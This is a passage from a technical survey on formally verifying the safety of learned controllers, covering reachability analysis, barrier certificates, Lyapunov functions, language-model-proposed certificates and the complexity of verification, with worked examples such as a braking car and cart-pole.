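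The procedure is the same for a decision tree. The verifier cuts the current set along the tree's thresholds so that each piece has a single action, moves each piece according to the plant's equations, and repeats. The drawback is that the number of pieces can grow exponentially, up to ℓᵏ after k steps for a tree with ℓ leaves. The undisturbed heater never has more than two pieces, because [20.1, 21] lies entirely above the threshold and (19, 19.9] entirely below it, so neither needs cutting in the next step.

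### When "unsafe" is a false alarm

Intervals describe the heater's temperatures exactly. With two or more variables, the exact set soon has a complicated shape, so most tools enclose it in a simpler one. Suppose that at some moment the braking car can be in only two states: 34 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, or 10 m away at 10 m/s. It can stop in time from both, since it needs 33.3 m in the first state and 8.3 m in the second. But the smallest box around these two states covers all distances from 10 to 34 m and all speeds from 10 to 20 m/s. This includes the state 10 m away at 20 m/s, from which the car would crash. No run reaches that state, but a verifier that works with the box has to report a possible collision.

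A proof based on an enclosure is still valid, because the enclosure contains every state that can occur. If the enclosure lies entirely outside the unsafe set, the plant is safe. If it lies entirely inside, a violation is certain, and Marzari and colleagues use this condition to define a violation for single decisions. Partial overlap does not imply that the plant is unsafe, as Akinwande and colleagues point out, since the overlap may consist only of states that cannot occur. To find out, an engineer can simulate runs from the suspect initial states, or divide the initial set into smaller pieces and repeat the check on each.

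The error also grows along the run. Suppose a plant turns its state by 45 degrees in each step, and a square encloses the initial set. After one step the square stands on a corner, and an upright box around it has to be 1.41 times as wide. The next step turns this larger box, so the box around it has to widen by the same factor again. After eight steps every state is back where it started, but the box is 16 times its original width. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. According to Manganaris and colleagues, early attempts to verify neural networks in closed loops often suffered from large over-approximation errors.

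One remedy is to use zonotopes, which are centrally symmetric shapes that a tool stores as a centre and a list of directions. A linear motion turns one zonotope into another exactly, so the rotating square causes no error. But when one of the tree's thresholds cuts a zonotope, the pieces are usually not zonotopes, and the tool introduces error by enclosing each piece in one. Boxes can be cut exactly at the thresholds, but the motion introduces error.

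Another remedy is to track where each state came from. CLIPPER, the tool that Akinwande and colleagues built for neural controllers, first computes an ordinary box for each step. If the boxes are too loose for a proof, it computes bounds that depend on the initial state and the disturbances. These bounds preserve links between variables, such as the nearer car also being the slower one. The researchers tried CLIPPER on twelve problems from the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, with horizons of 10 to 50 steps. It proved six of the eight properties that hold, taking between half a second and 14 minutes for each. None of the five other tools in the comparison could prove the remaining two, which concern a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a docking spacecraft. CLIPPER still reports its results as boxes. The researchers think this is why CORA, a tool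 that uses zonotopes, was faster on the three problems in which a vehicle turns.

### High scores and failed proofs

Ten steps is a short time to balance a pole. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, used boxes to find out how many more steps such proofs can cover. They used the same initial set as the 2018 proof. The pole must stay within 0.2094 radians (12 degrees) of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre, and the target is 200 steps. The model has no disturbances. The verifier rounds every bound outwards so that rounding errors can't invalidate a proof.

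The researchers selected six decision trees, three trained with VIPER and three with SYMPOL, that each scored at least 490 out of 500 on average. All six passed the check for ten steps, but none passed for 200, and for one tree the proof got no further than step 27. The task gives one point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, which is exactly the property being checked, so a badly chosen reward does not explain these results. But averaging the score over random starts hides rare failures.

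In one of the trees, only 12 of the 10⁸ random starts that König and colleagues simulated led to a failure before step 200. A developer who ran 1,000 test episodes would have had about a 0.01% chance of seeing a failure, and would have needed nearly six million episodes for an even chance. The three VIPER trees came from a batch of 21, and simulation found real failures in 20 of those. When simulation finds no failures, the lack of a proof may be due to a false alarm or to the verifier running out of memory.

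VESPA is also a method for repairing such trees. It repeats four steps:

1. Push boxes through the loop until one of them leaves the safe set.
2. Trace the offending part of that box ten steps back, along the actions that led to it, to reach states where a better action might still prevent the failure.
3. Train the tree further, starting half of the episodes in those states and half in the ordinary initial set.
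4. Verify the new tree and keep it if the proof reaches at least as far as before.

König and colleagues also tried the method on a version of MountainCar in which the car can vary its force. The property to verify is that the car reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps. The verifier uses zonotopes and divides the range of starting positions into 16,384 slices. For this task, the method traces failures all the way back to the start and keeps a new tree only if the verifier can prove more slices safe with it. As a control, the researchers ran the same loop without counterexamples, so every training episode began in the ordinary initial set.

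| Result | Before | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: average number of steps proved | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: average return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Cart-pole: runs that hit the memory limit | – | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| Mountain car: runs ending in a full proof | – | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain car: average return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

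The repair works well on the mountain car. None of the 12 original trees was safe, and the verifier could prove success for only 56% of the slices on average. The 53 full proofs cover every starting position the task allows, whereas earlier proofs for related controllers covered 15 to 30% of the range.

The cart-pole results are more mixed. Counterexamples clearly speed up the repair, since two rounds with them achieved about as much as ten without. But the control runs also gained 21 steps, compared with 29 for the full method, so much of the improvement comes from further training combined with verification. The comparison is uncertain because most of the repair runs hit the memory limit before the verifier finished. The limit is also why no tree has a proof for all 200 steps.

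Return fell from 496 to 423 mostly because a minority of trees became much worse; the median is still 492. König and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is that the extra training stops each episode at step 200, whereas the return counts 500 steps. A tree can therefore gain a proof that covers more steps but perform worse after the period the proof is meant to cover.

The researchers also measured how often their verifier raises false alarms. For the mountain car, they examined 2,737 slices that had no proof and found a real failure in 98.6% of them. The cart-pole results were worse. In a typical step the boxes are at most 0.02% too wide, but a box that extends slightly across a threshold produces an extra piece with the wrong action, which the verifier must also follow. In 21 cases the researchers took the part of the initial set that led to the first violation and cut it into 16 smaller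 boxes. In 16 of those cases, every smaller box got past the step where the violation had appeared, so the alarm at that step was false, although a real failure may come later. Starting training episodes near a false alarm may still be useful, as the faster repair with counterexamples suggests.

### Between two decisions

These checks test the plant's state only when the controller acts. This is enough for the braking car because it never reverses, so if it hits the obstacle mid-cycle, d is still zero or less at the next decision.

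Checking a drone's position only at the sampling instants can miss a violation, because the drone can leave its permitted area and return between two samples. Suppose a drone must stay within 1 m of a line and its controller picks a new action every 0.2 s. At one decision the drone is 0.98 m from the line and moving away at 1 m/s, and the controller makes it accelerate back at 10 m/s². After t seconds its distance from the line is 0.98 + t − 5t² metres. It is 1.03 m away after 0.1 s, which breaks the limit, and is back at 0.98 m by the next decision.

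Many discrete-time models also simplify the motion. For the ARCH-COMP problems, Akinwande and colleagues use Euler's method, which assumes that the state changes at a constant rate throughout each step. If a car accelerates steadily from rest and travels 100 m in 100 cycles, Euler's method gives 99 m. The real car would then be a metre closer to the obstacle than the modelled car in the proof.

In 2023, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, presented the first algorithm that verifies decision trees without this simplification. The algorithm relies on the fact that the action stays constant between decisions, so that within a cycle only the equations of motion matter. For each cycle it does the following:

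1. Send the current set down the tree. If all its states pass or all fail a test, the set follows that branch whole. Otherwise, cut the set at the threshold and send each part down its own branch.
2. For each part, compute a Taylor model of the motion under the chosen action. This is a polynomial in the starting state and time, together with an interval that bounds the error.
3. Evaluate the Taylor model over the whole cycle. The result contains every state that the plant passes through, and none of these may be unsafe.
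4. Evaluate it at the end of the cycle to obtain the set for the next decision.

The drone's polynomial is 0.98 + t − 5t². A sound evaluation over all times from 0 to 0.2 s includes the peak of 1.03 m, so the verifier cannot report the drone as safe.

Most of the error comes from the cuts. It is hard to cut a curved set exactly, so the algorithm encloses the parts in boxes. Schilling and colleagues found that the difficulty therefore depends more on how often a set straddles a threshold than on the size of the tree. Their largest tree, with 177 nodes, steers a quadrotor along a corridor for 30 cycles of 0.2 s, and a laptop verified this in under seven minutes. Earlier researchers had verified the neural network that this tree imitates, but they had to divide the initial set into 16 parts and spend 10 to 59 minutes on each. A general-purpose tool for systems that mix programs and motion got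 stuck on the cart-pole problem at the first cut, in the fifth of 25 cycles.

Some of the proofs start from very small sets. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that must swing its tip up to a given height, the initial set consists of a single point and a box only 0.001 wide in each angle. Schilling and colleagues also tried a harder version of cart-pole, in which the pole starts hanging down, but their first attempt at a proof failed.

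For the ordinary version, Schilling and colleagues obtained a proof with no time limit. Their five-node tree pushes the cart to the left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 or its angular velocity is at most −0.201, and to the right otherwise. The algorithm followed the loop for 25 cycles of 0.02 s, and the angle never exceeded 0.06. Within that half second, the newly computed sets also lay inside earlier ones, as with the heater, so the pole stays up for ever. König and colleagues could not prove their property for 200 steps, or four seconds, on much the same plant, but their trees were larger and their property also limits the cart's position. In the proof by Schilling and colleagues, the sets lie inside earlier ones only in the angle and angular velocity, which are the tree's only inputs, so the theorem does not limit how far the cart travels while it balances the pole.

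## Proving safety for all future time

Schilling and colleagues could drop the time limit from their cart-pole proof because the sets they computed soon fell inside earlier ones. For many controllers this never happens, and a step-by-step computation then proves only as many steps as it has followed. A proof for all future time needs an invariant, which is a set of states with three properties:

- It contains the whole initial set.
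- It contains no unsafe state.
- Every step from a state in the set leads to another state in the set, whatever the disturbance.

As with the heater's temperature band, a run that starts in such a set never leaves it. The verifier has to check only one step, but from every state in the set. Every safe closed loop has an invariant, because its reachable set has all three properties, but finding one simple enough to check is hard.

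The safety requirement itself is usually not an invariant. For the braking car, the set d > 0 contains every permitted start and excludes every collision, but it also contains states from which a crash is unavoidable, such as 1 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. An invariant has to exclude all such states.

### A safe distance for the braking car

The program for the braking car had the form "if C(d, v), then choose a between 0 and 2, otherwise set a to −6", with the test C still missing. An invariant supplies it. Let b be the braking rate, A the maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between decisions. Under full braking, the car stops after v/b seconds and covers v²/(2b) metres, so it can still stop in time if

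v² ≤ 2bd

A car at rest meets this condition at any distance. The condition also rules out a collision, because v² is never negative and so d cannot be either. (At equality the car stops just touching the obstacle. To prove the strict d > 0, replace ≤ with < and ≥ with > throughout.)

That leaves the steps. Call 2bd − v² the margin. While the car brakes, the margin changes at the rate −2bv + 2bv = 0, so braking preserves it exactly. While the car accelerates at A, the margin shrinks at the rate 2(A + b)v or faster, and the controller may be unable to intervene for ε seconds. It must therefore check in advance that the margin will last. After t seconds of acceleration, the speed is v + At and the distance is d − vt − At²/2, so the invariant still holds if

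(v + At)² ≤ 2b(d − vt − At²/2)

Collecting the terms gives 2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(At² + 2vt). The right-hand side grows with t, so the worst case is t = ε. It also grows with A, so a gentler acceleration is safe whenever the maximum is. Dividing by 2b gives the test C:

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

At 20 m/s, with A = 2, b = 6 and ε = 0.1, the required distance is 36.01 m. The car needs 33.33 m of this to stop from 20 m/s. It covers another 2.01 m while it accelerates for one more cycle, and the extra speed adds 0.67 m to the braking distance.

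Earlier, a car that started from rest at 200 m and braked only in the last 10 m hit the obstacle at about 25 m/s. With the new test, the same car accelerates for 12.2 seconds, begins to brake at 24.4 m/s with 51.2 m left, and stops about 1.5 m short of the obstacle.

### One proof for every car

In the stop-sign model of Fulton and colleagues, which uses letters in place of the numbers, the car is at position x and the sign at position m, so d is m − x. The formula assumes only that A is not negative, b is positive, and the car starts at a speed from which it can still stop. KeYmaera X can prove it once the user supplies the invariant. A proof of this kind goes through four stages:

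1. The rule for loops replaces "any number of repetitions" with three goals, which are the three properties of an invariant.
2. For the goal about steps, the prover takes the program apart. The choice between braking and accelerating becomes two cases, and the test C becomes an assumption in the accelerating case.
3. The prover replaces the equations of motion with their solution, for every duration up to ε. For motions without a simple solution, it can work with rates of change instead, as in the argument that braking preserves the margin.
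4. What remains is a statement about inequalities between polynomials. An algebraic procedure decides whether it is true for all real values of the letters.

The last stage can be very slow when there are many variables, but here there are few. The theorem also covers a wet road that reduces the braking rate to 3 m/s², provided the program uses this value in its calculations. The required distance at 20 m/s is then 70.02 m.

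### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

The braking car's invariant consists of all states in which the function B = v² − 2bd is zero or negative. A function that describes an invariant by its sign in this way is a barrier certificate. It has to meet three conditions:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s.
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- No step leads from a state with B ≤ 0 to a state with B > 0.

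Researchers often replace the last condition with a stricter one that is easier to work with. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) requires that B never increase in any step, even far from the boundary. The braking car's function fails this test because B rises from −1,608, when the car starts from rest at 134 m, to −8, when it reaches 20 m/s with 34 m left. The invariant is still valid because B never passes zero. The stricter condition makes the search a convex problem, for which fast solvers exist, because a weighted average of two functions that meet the condition also meets it.

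For continuous motion, *BarrierBench* examines only the boundary, where B = 0, and requires B to be falling there. The braking car fails this version too, because B stays constant under full braking. Failure to find a certificate therefore does not show that the controller is unsafe.

Lyapunov functions can similarly prove stability. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every run, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction. If these conditions hold throughout a bounded region V ≤ ρ, that region is an invariant, and every run that starts in it approaches the target.

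Take a plant with a single variable that follows x′ = −x + x³, and let V = x². Then V′ = 2x·x′ = −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative whenever x is between −1 and 1 but not zero. The plant therefore returns to zero from any starting point in that range, but it moves further and further away if it starts at x = 1.1.

### Finding certificates with sums of squares

If the plant and the controller are polynomials, a computer can search for certificates of this kind. The user chooses the maximum degree of B or V, and the coefficients are the unknowns. Each condition requires that some polynomial is never negative. This is hard to check in general, but easy for a polynomial that is a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² can never be negative because it equals (x − y)² + y². A sum-of-squares solver looks for coefficients that let it write every condition in this form. Some polynomials that are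 never negative are not sums of squares, so the solver can miss a certificate that exists.

Most conditions need to hold only in part of the state space. To find the largest ρ for the plant above, one can ask the solver for a number λ ≥ 0 such that, for all x,

−λV′ − (ρ − V)x² ≥ 0

Wherever V is below ρ and x is not zero, the second term is negative, so V′ must be negative to offset it. Where V is above ρ, the second term is positive and V′ may be positive too. With V = x², the left-hand side equals (2λ − ρ)x² + (1 − 2λ)x⁴. This is a sum of squares if ρ ≤ 2λ ≤ 1, so the largest possible ρ is 1, which is the true limit of the stable region.

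*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* applies this technique to the pole on a cart. Neither the network nor the tree from the first experiment was stable, so the researchers trained a new tree to imitate a controller that was computed from the equations of motion and is stable near the upright position. The new tree has three nodes, with a linear formula at each leaf instead of a fixed action. In 3.9 seconds the solver found a stable region containing all states in which the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity are within 0.03 of zero. For the pole's angle, this is less than 2 degrees. The region is small, but a method that checked the states piece by piece ran for more than ten minutes and verified a region with 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume.

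The proof approximates the true motion with a degree-5 polynomial and, like the ten-step proof, leaves no margin for the approximation error. The paper's treatment of the tree also has a gap. The paper computes the stable region for the linear formula at the leaf containing the upright position, then keeps only the part of that region inside the leaf. But a run could start in that part and cross into another leaf, where a different formula applies. The argument is sound if some region V ≤ ρ lies entirely inside the leaf, because no run leaves such a region.

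### Searching for a program and its certificate together

In all the examples so far, the program came first and the proof second. Zhu and colleagues search for both, with a trained neural network as a guide. For a pendulum that must stay upright, the user supplies a sketch, which is a program with unknown numbers in it:

return θ₁·angle + θ₂·angular velocity

A random search chooses the values of θ₁ and θ₂. In each round, it creates two versions of the program by changing the values slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, runs both, and shifts the values towards the better version. A version scores well if its actions resemble the network's in the states it visits, but its score drops sharply if it enters an unsafe state. For the pendulum, the search found −12.05 and −5.87. A sum-of-squares solver then looks for a barrier certificate for the finished program.

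The network was useful even though it doesn't appear in the program. When Zhu and colleagues also limited the pendulum's control action to values between −1 and 1, they could not train a suitable linear rule directly, despite many attempts. They found one quickly when they had a network for it to imitate.

If the solver finds no certificate, the algorithm picks one initial state and repeatedly halves the range of initial states around it until the solver finds a certificate for some rule. That certificate usually covers more than the reduced range, since the proof holds wherever B ≤ 0. The algorithm then picks an initial state that no certificate covers and repeats the process until an SMT solver confirms that the certificates together cover the whole initial set.

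Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches:

x′ = y, y′ = −0.6y − x − x³ + a

Here x is the position, y the velocity and a the control action. Runs start with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and both must stay between −5 and 5. The algorithm found two linear rules, each with a certificate of degree 4. Neither certificate covers every starting state, as two examples show. The values of B come from the published coefficients, which are rounded.

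| Start (x, y) | B₁, for the rule a = 0.39x − 1.41y | B₂, for the rule a = 0.88x − 2.34y |
|---|---|---|
| (2.249, 2) | 1,129: not covered | −164: covered |
| (−2.5, −2) | −1.2: covered | 213: not covered |

The finished program combines the two rules:

- If B₁(x, y) ≤ 0, return 0.39x − 1.41y.
- Otherwise, if B₂(x, y) ≤ 0, return 0.88x − 2.34y.
- Otherwise, abort.

Together the two regions form an invariant. While B₁ ≤ 0, the program uses the rule that keeps B₁ ≤ 0. In the rest of the combined region, B₂ ≤ 0, and the program uses the other rule, which keeps the state in the second region. The state may also pass from there into the first region.

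In the model, no run from the initial set reaches the "abort" branch. A real oscillator could reach it after a strong push, or if the model is slightly wrong. Aborting the program would not stop the mass on the spring, and the proof does not cover its motion after that.

The model also simplifies the plant's equations. Zhu and colleagues replace the continuous motion with Euler steps of 0.01 seconds, and acknowledge that this can be a poor approximation for highly nonlinear plants. They also replace terms such as sines with Taylor polynomials. A polynomial of degree 3, for instance, gives the sine of 20 degrees correctly to four decimal places, but gives 0.925 instead of 1 for the sine of 90 degrees. The guarantee for all future time therefore applies to the simplified plant. Extending it to the original equations would require bounds on the errors from both approximations.

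Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 15 plants with between 2 and 18 state variables, and it produced a verified program for every one. Each program took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes to produce, and four needed more than one rule. Zhu and colleagues then used the programs as safety guards for the original networks.

The degree of a certificate greatly affects how long the tool takes to find it. In the table, the number of coefficients is the number of terms that a polynomial of the given degree can have, and "timeout" means the tool found no suitable certificate within two hours.

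| Plant | State variables | Degree | Coefficients | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 2 | 6 | timeout |
| Pendulum | 2 | 4 | 15 | 22.6 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 8 | 45 | 23.6 s |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 2 | 153 | 172.9 s |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 4 | 4,845 | 540.2 s |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 8 | 735,471 | timeout |

The timeouts at low and high degree have different causes. A degree 2 certificate is probably too simple to separate the pendulum's safe runs from its unsafe states. For the platoon, degree 2 is enough, and degree 8 involves far too many unknowns.

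### Certificates proposed by language models

A sum-of-squares solver needs polynomials and a fixed degree. A language model can propose a certificate function of any form, and a separate tool then checks it. *BarrierBench* tests this on 100 systems with up to eight state variables, 68 of which also need a controller. From a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 produced valid certificates for 41 systems. With examples of similar solved problems and feedback from failed checks, it produced them for 90. The same additions raised GPT-4o's total from 17 to 46.

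Some of the certificates are simple enough to check by hand. In one system, a step takes (x₁, x₂) to (−0.01x₂, 0.01x₁). Runs start with x₁ between 0.1 and 0.4 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.55, and the unsafe states have x₁ between 0.45 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.6 and 1. The language model proposed B = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5. The largest value of x₁² + x₂² in the initial set is 0.4625, and the smallest in the unsafe set is 0.5625, so B is negative throughout the initial set and positive throughout the unsafe set. Each step divides the state's distance from the origin by 100, so B never increases.

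The example also shows how easy some of these problems are. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) kept only 32 of the 100 systems for their own benchmark. They dropped most of the others because the controller could cancel the difficult terms or because the extra variables added nothing new. One four-variable system in *BarrierBench* has a separate, unlimited input for each variable, whereas a car has only an engine, brakes and steering, all of limited strength. The *BarrierBench* verifier may also replace difficult terms with Taylor approximations, so some proofs concern slightly different plants.

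Cao and colleagues keep the original equations and conditions. Their system splits each proposal into separate conditions and sends most of them to SMT solvers. If the solvers run out of time or give only an approximate answer, a language model tries to write a proof in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core checks every step. The language model can't change the statement it has to prove, and the system rejects proofs with gaps or extra assumptions.

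One of their examples has a cosine in its equations. Runs start within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a circle of radius 1 around (2, 2). The language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed B = x₁² + x₂² − 1 (Cao and colleagues use the opposite sign) and a controller with two inputs, −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and −x₂/(1 + x₂²). SMT solvers confirmed the signs of B and the limits on the inputs, but failed to show within 30 seconds that B is falling on the boundary. The Lean proof succeeded on the third attempt. On the boundary x₁² + x₂² = 1, the controller's terms contribute at most −1 to the rate of change of B and the other terms at most 0.7, so B falls at a rate of at least 0.3.

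The full system verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems, compared with 57 using SMT solvers alone, 60 using Lean alone, and 63 using both checkers but only one proposal per problem and no feedback. Most of the 24 failures occurred because time ran out or the language model's output was unusable, so they do not indicate that the benchmark systems are unsafe.

Cao and colleagues also rechecked certificates from five older methods, which had verified 19 of the 51 systems they could handle. Only 11 of the 19 results held up under the exact conditions. Of the other eight, four relied on a solver's approximate answer, and four came from a sum-of-squares method that computes with rounded numbers. Some older methods also leave out a small area around the target when they check a Lyapunov function, so a plant can satisfy every condition they check and still circle the target forever.

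A wrong proposal does no harm in these systems as long as the checker is sound. Suppose a language model proposes the invariant v² ≤ 40d for the braking car. The state with v = 20 and d = 10 satisfies it. After 0.1 seconds of full braking, v² is 376.4 and 40d is 321.2, so the checker rejects the proposal and can return this state as a counterexample. But if an engineer has entered the braking rate as 20 m/s² instead of 6, v² ≤ 40d is a correct invariant of the model, and the checker will accept it even though the real car, at 20 m/s and 10 m from the obstacle, will crash.

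## Which properties can be checked, and at what cost

Verification tools often stop without an answer, and engineers need to know in advance when this is likely. They can use complexity theory to identify questions that no algorithm can answer in every case, and others that can take impractically long. Beyond that, they rely on experience with particular plants and programs.

### Why no tool can prove every safe controller safe

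Schilling and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every decision tree, whether the closed loop is safe for all future time. This is true even if each action only adds fixed amounts to the state variables.

Their proof shows that such a tree can imitate a two-counter machine, a very simple kind of computer. The machine has two counters, which hold whole numbers from zero upwards, and a numbered list of instructions. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to another instruction if a counter is zero, or stop. No algorithm can tell, for every such list, whether the machine ever stops. Take this one:

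1. Add one to counter 1.
2. If counter 2 is zero, jump to instruction 1.
3. Stop.

In the matching plant, x₁ and x₂ hold the counters and p holds the number of the current instruction. The tree tests p to find the instruction and returns the changes that the instruction makes:

| Tests in the tree | Change to x₁ | Change to x₂ | Change to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ≤ 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 < p ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
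| 1 < p ≤ 2 and x₂ > 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| p > 2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Only "stop" takes p to 0. If p = 0 is the unsafe set, the closed loop is safe exactly when the machine never stops. A verifier that always gave the right answer could therefore tell which machines stop, which is impossible. (Schilling and colleagues make p = 0 the goal instead, but the construction is the same.)

This tree is easy to prove safe, even though a step-by-step computation never finishes. Starting from x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and p = 1, the machine alternates between instructions 1 and 2 while x₁ grows forever. But the states with x₂ = 0 and p equal to 1 or 2 form an invariant, so p never reaches 0. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every tree, but not a proof for a particular one, such as the five-node cart-pole controller. Unsafe trees can also still be detected, because in these simple plants a search through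 longer and longer runs eventually finds any violation.

With a fixed number of steps, the question becomes decidable for these plants, but it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with input size. The complete problems are the hardest of these, and all known algorithms for them can take exponential time. The question is in PSPACE because an algorithm can guess a starting state and simulate the run, storing only the current state and a step counter. A counter for a million steps needs only 20 bits, though the simulation still takes a million steps. To show that the question is as hard as any in PSPACE, Schilling and colleagues simulate a computer with limited memory, using one state variable per memory cell. Their hard cases therefore combine many state variables with an enormous number of steps, whereas a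 ten-step proof for a pole on a cart involves few of either.

### Exact classes and approximate answers

A plant controlled by a decision tree is a special case of a hybrid automaton, a model that switches between several laws of continuous motion. In the 1990s, Henzinger and colleagues identified classes of hybrid automata for which an algorithm can always decide whether a run can enter a given set of states. In one such class, each variable changes at a rate within a fixed interval, and whenever that interval changes, the variable must restart from a new value. A timer that restarts at zero meets this condition, but a car's position doesn't, because the car stays where it is when its speed changes. Without the restart condition, the problem is undecidable in general.

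Nonlinear plants are harder still. According to Schilling and colleagues, reachability is undecidable for them even without a controller. In 2012, Gao, Avigad and Clarke showed that a slightly weaker question is decidable for a wide range of nonlinear functions, including sines and exponentials. The user puts bounds on all the variables and chooses a small tolerance δ. The solver then either proves that a violation is impossible or reports that one becomes possible when the conditions are loosened by δ. Such a report may be a false alarm.

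For example, suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes fully, so that it needs 33.33 m to stop. With a tolerance of 0.1 m on the final gap, the solver's answer depends on the starting distance:

- From 34 m, the car stops with 0.67 m to spare, and the solver must report it as safe.
- From 33 m, the car crashes, and the solver must report a possible violation.
- From 33.4 m, the car stops with 0.07 m to spare, and the solver may give either answer.

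A false alarm in the third case is still useful, since a car that avoids a crash by 7 cm in a model is hardly safe on a road. However, the method does not remove the computation needed for the search, and a solver can still run out of time.

### What makes a check expensive

The number of state variables is often the first obstacle to verification. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 cells for two variables and 10¹² for six. Methods that track sets of states avoid the grid, but they often need to split the initial set. Halving the range of every variable gives 4 pieces for two variables and 4,096 for twelve.

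The computation needed to check a property over a long horizon depends on whether the controller makes nearby trajectories converge. For example, suppose a plant has one variable x, which starts at zero, and a disturbance e between −0.1 and 0.1 at each step. If x_next = 0.5x + e, x always stays within 0.2 of zero. If x_next = 1.1x + e, x can be 116 away from zero after 50 steps. Approximation errors behave like extra disturbances, so they fade in the first plant and grow in the second.

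Nonlinearity matters more when the sets are large, because simple approximations of terms such as sines are accurate only over a small range. A proof method that works for a small initial set may therefore fail for a larger one, even if the controller is safe when started anywhere in either set.

The main computation in verifying a decision tree comes from sets of states that straddle a threshold, so the number of branches is a poor guide to how much is needed. Schilling and colleagues add that even these sets don't have to be split if the leaves on both sides give the same action. When the actions differ, the two parts can move far apart. Neural networks with continuous outputs usually give similar actions for similar states, which helps methods that track sets. A network can therefore be easier to verify over many steps, even though a tree is easier to analyse at a single state.

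### Whether distillation still pays

The best-known evidence for distillation, the Atari Pong comparison in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, measures robustness at single states. The tree was far faster to check than the network because solving one small linear program per leaf gives the distance to the nearest state with a different action. Suppose the braking car is at distance d = 14 m and speed v = 8 m/s, and its tree outputs "accelerate". One "brake" leaf covers d ≤ 10 and v > 5, and the other covers d ≤ 20 and v > 15. The first is 4 m away and the second is 7 m/s away, so the action stays the same as long as neither reading changes by 4 or more.

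Later research tested whether the advantage extends to whole runs and to larger controllers. A tree ensemble sums each action's scores from many trees and picks the action with the highest total. If three trees score "accelerate" at 6, 5 and 1, and "brake" at 1, 8 and 5, the totals are 12 and 14, so the car brakes. Ensembles can represent more complicated rules than a single tree of the same depth, but a verifier has to consider combinations of leaves from all the trees.

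In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024), Jain, Cascioli and colleagues trained tree ensembles to imitate neural networks on tasks such as stacking blocks, transporting goods and steering a small robot. Their verifier groups states by the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gap exceeds 10 m, and uses a solver to find which groups the controller can move between. If no chain of moves leads from the start to an unsafe group, the controller is safe. Otherwise, the verifier checks whether the chain corresponds to a real run and adds questions if it does not.

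With one exception, the ensembles were faster to verify than the networks, often by orders of magnitude. Some proofs took seconds for the ensemble but timed out after 12 hours for the network. Most ensembles also matched their networks closely in simulation. Much of the speed came from Veritas, a solver built for tree ensembles. Except on the smallest problems, it was at least ten times faster than the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi.

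A proof that an ensemble is safe may not hold for the network it imitates. In one case, a network controlling a robot could drive it into a wall, but the ensembles that imitated the network turned away at the last step, and the verifier proved them safe. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence.

*Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) uses binary decision diagrams, the older data structure that unrolling was meant to replace in 1999. A diagram can store a very large set of whole-number states compactly. The paper's fastest method works out the ensemble's choices only for the states it has just reached. Within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, it settled 27 of 30 controllers, compared with 26 for the method of Jain and colleagues. The difference in time was larger, with one controller for a medium-sized block-stacking task taking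 138 seconds instead of 3,153.

Their results also show that the computation needed for verification is hard to predict from a controller's size. In the largest block-stacking task, a variant of the method took 72 minutes to verify an ensemble of 30 trees with a depth limit of 15. For another ensemble, with 20 trees and a depth limit of 8, no method gave a conclusive result, although the researchers could rule out violations within the first 28 steps.

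Neural-network verifiers have also improved. Many now pass upper and lower bounds through a network's layers and combine this with branch and bound. Marzari and colleagues report that such tools consistently outperform exact solvers as the number of properties grows. But checking one decision of a ReLU network is still NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Finding all the inputs that lead to unsafe actions is harder still. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one found 91% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds.

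These gains mostly concern single decisions. The survey notes a lack of standard benchmarks for whole runs of learned policies, although the ARCH-COMP competition includes neural controllers in closed loops. The survey also lists controllers that current methods handle poorly, including recurrent networks and transformers. A recurrent network carries a memory of earlier inputs, so a verifier must work out which memories can occur. Transformers use operations that are not piecewise linear, so many existing techniques do not apply to them.

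Distillation therefore probably helps less than it did in 2018 with checking single decisions. It still seems to help a great deal for tasks with whole-number states and a few fixed actions, although Jain and colleagues verified their networks with Marabou, a successor of Reluplex, and did not try a bound-based tool such as α,β-CROWN. The advantage is uncertain in continuous plants, because trees switch abruptly between actions.

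A controller can also keep a simple form without abrupt switches. In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (2023), Tian, Zhi and colleagues divide the state space into boxes before training. The network receives only the limits of the box that contains the current state, and outputs the coefficients of a linear rule for that box. After training, the researchers read off one rule per box, and these rules reproduce the controller exactly.

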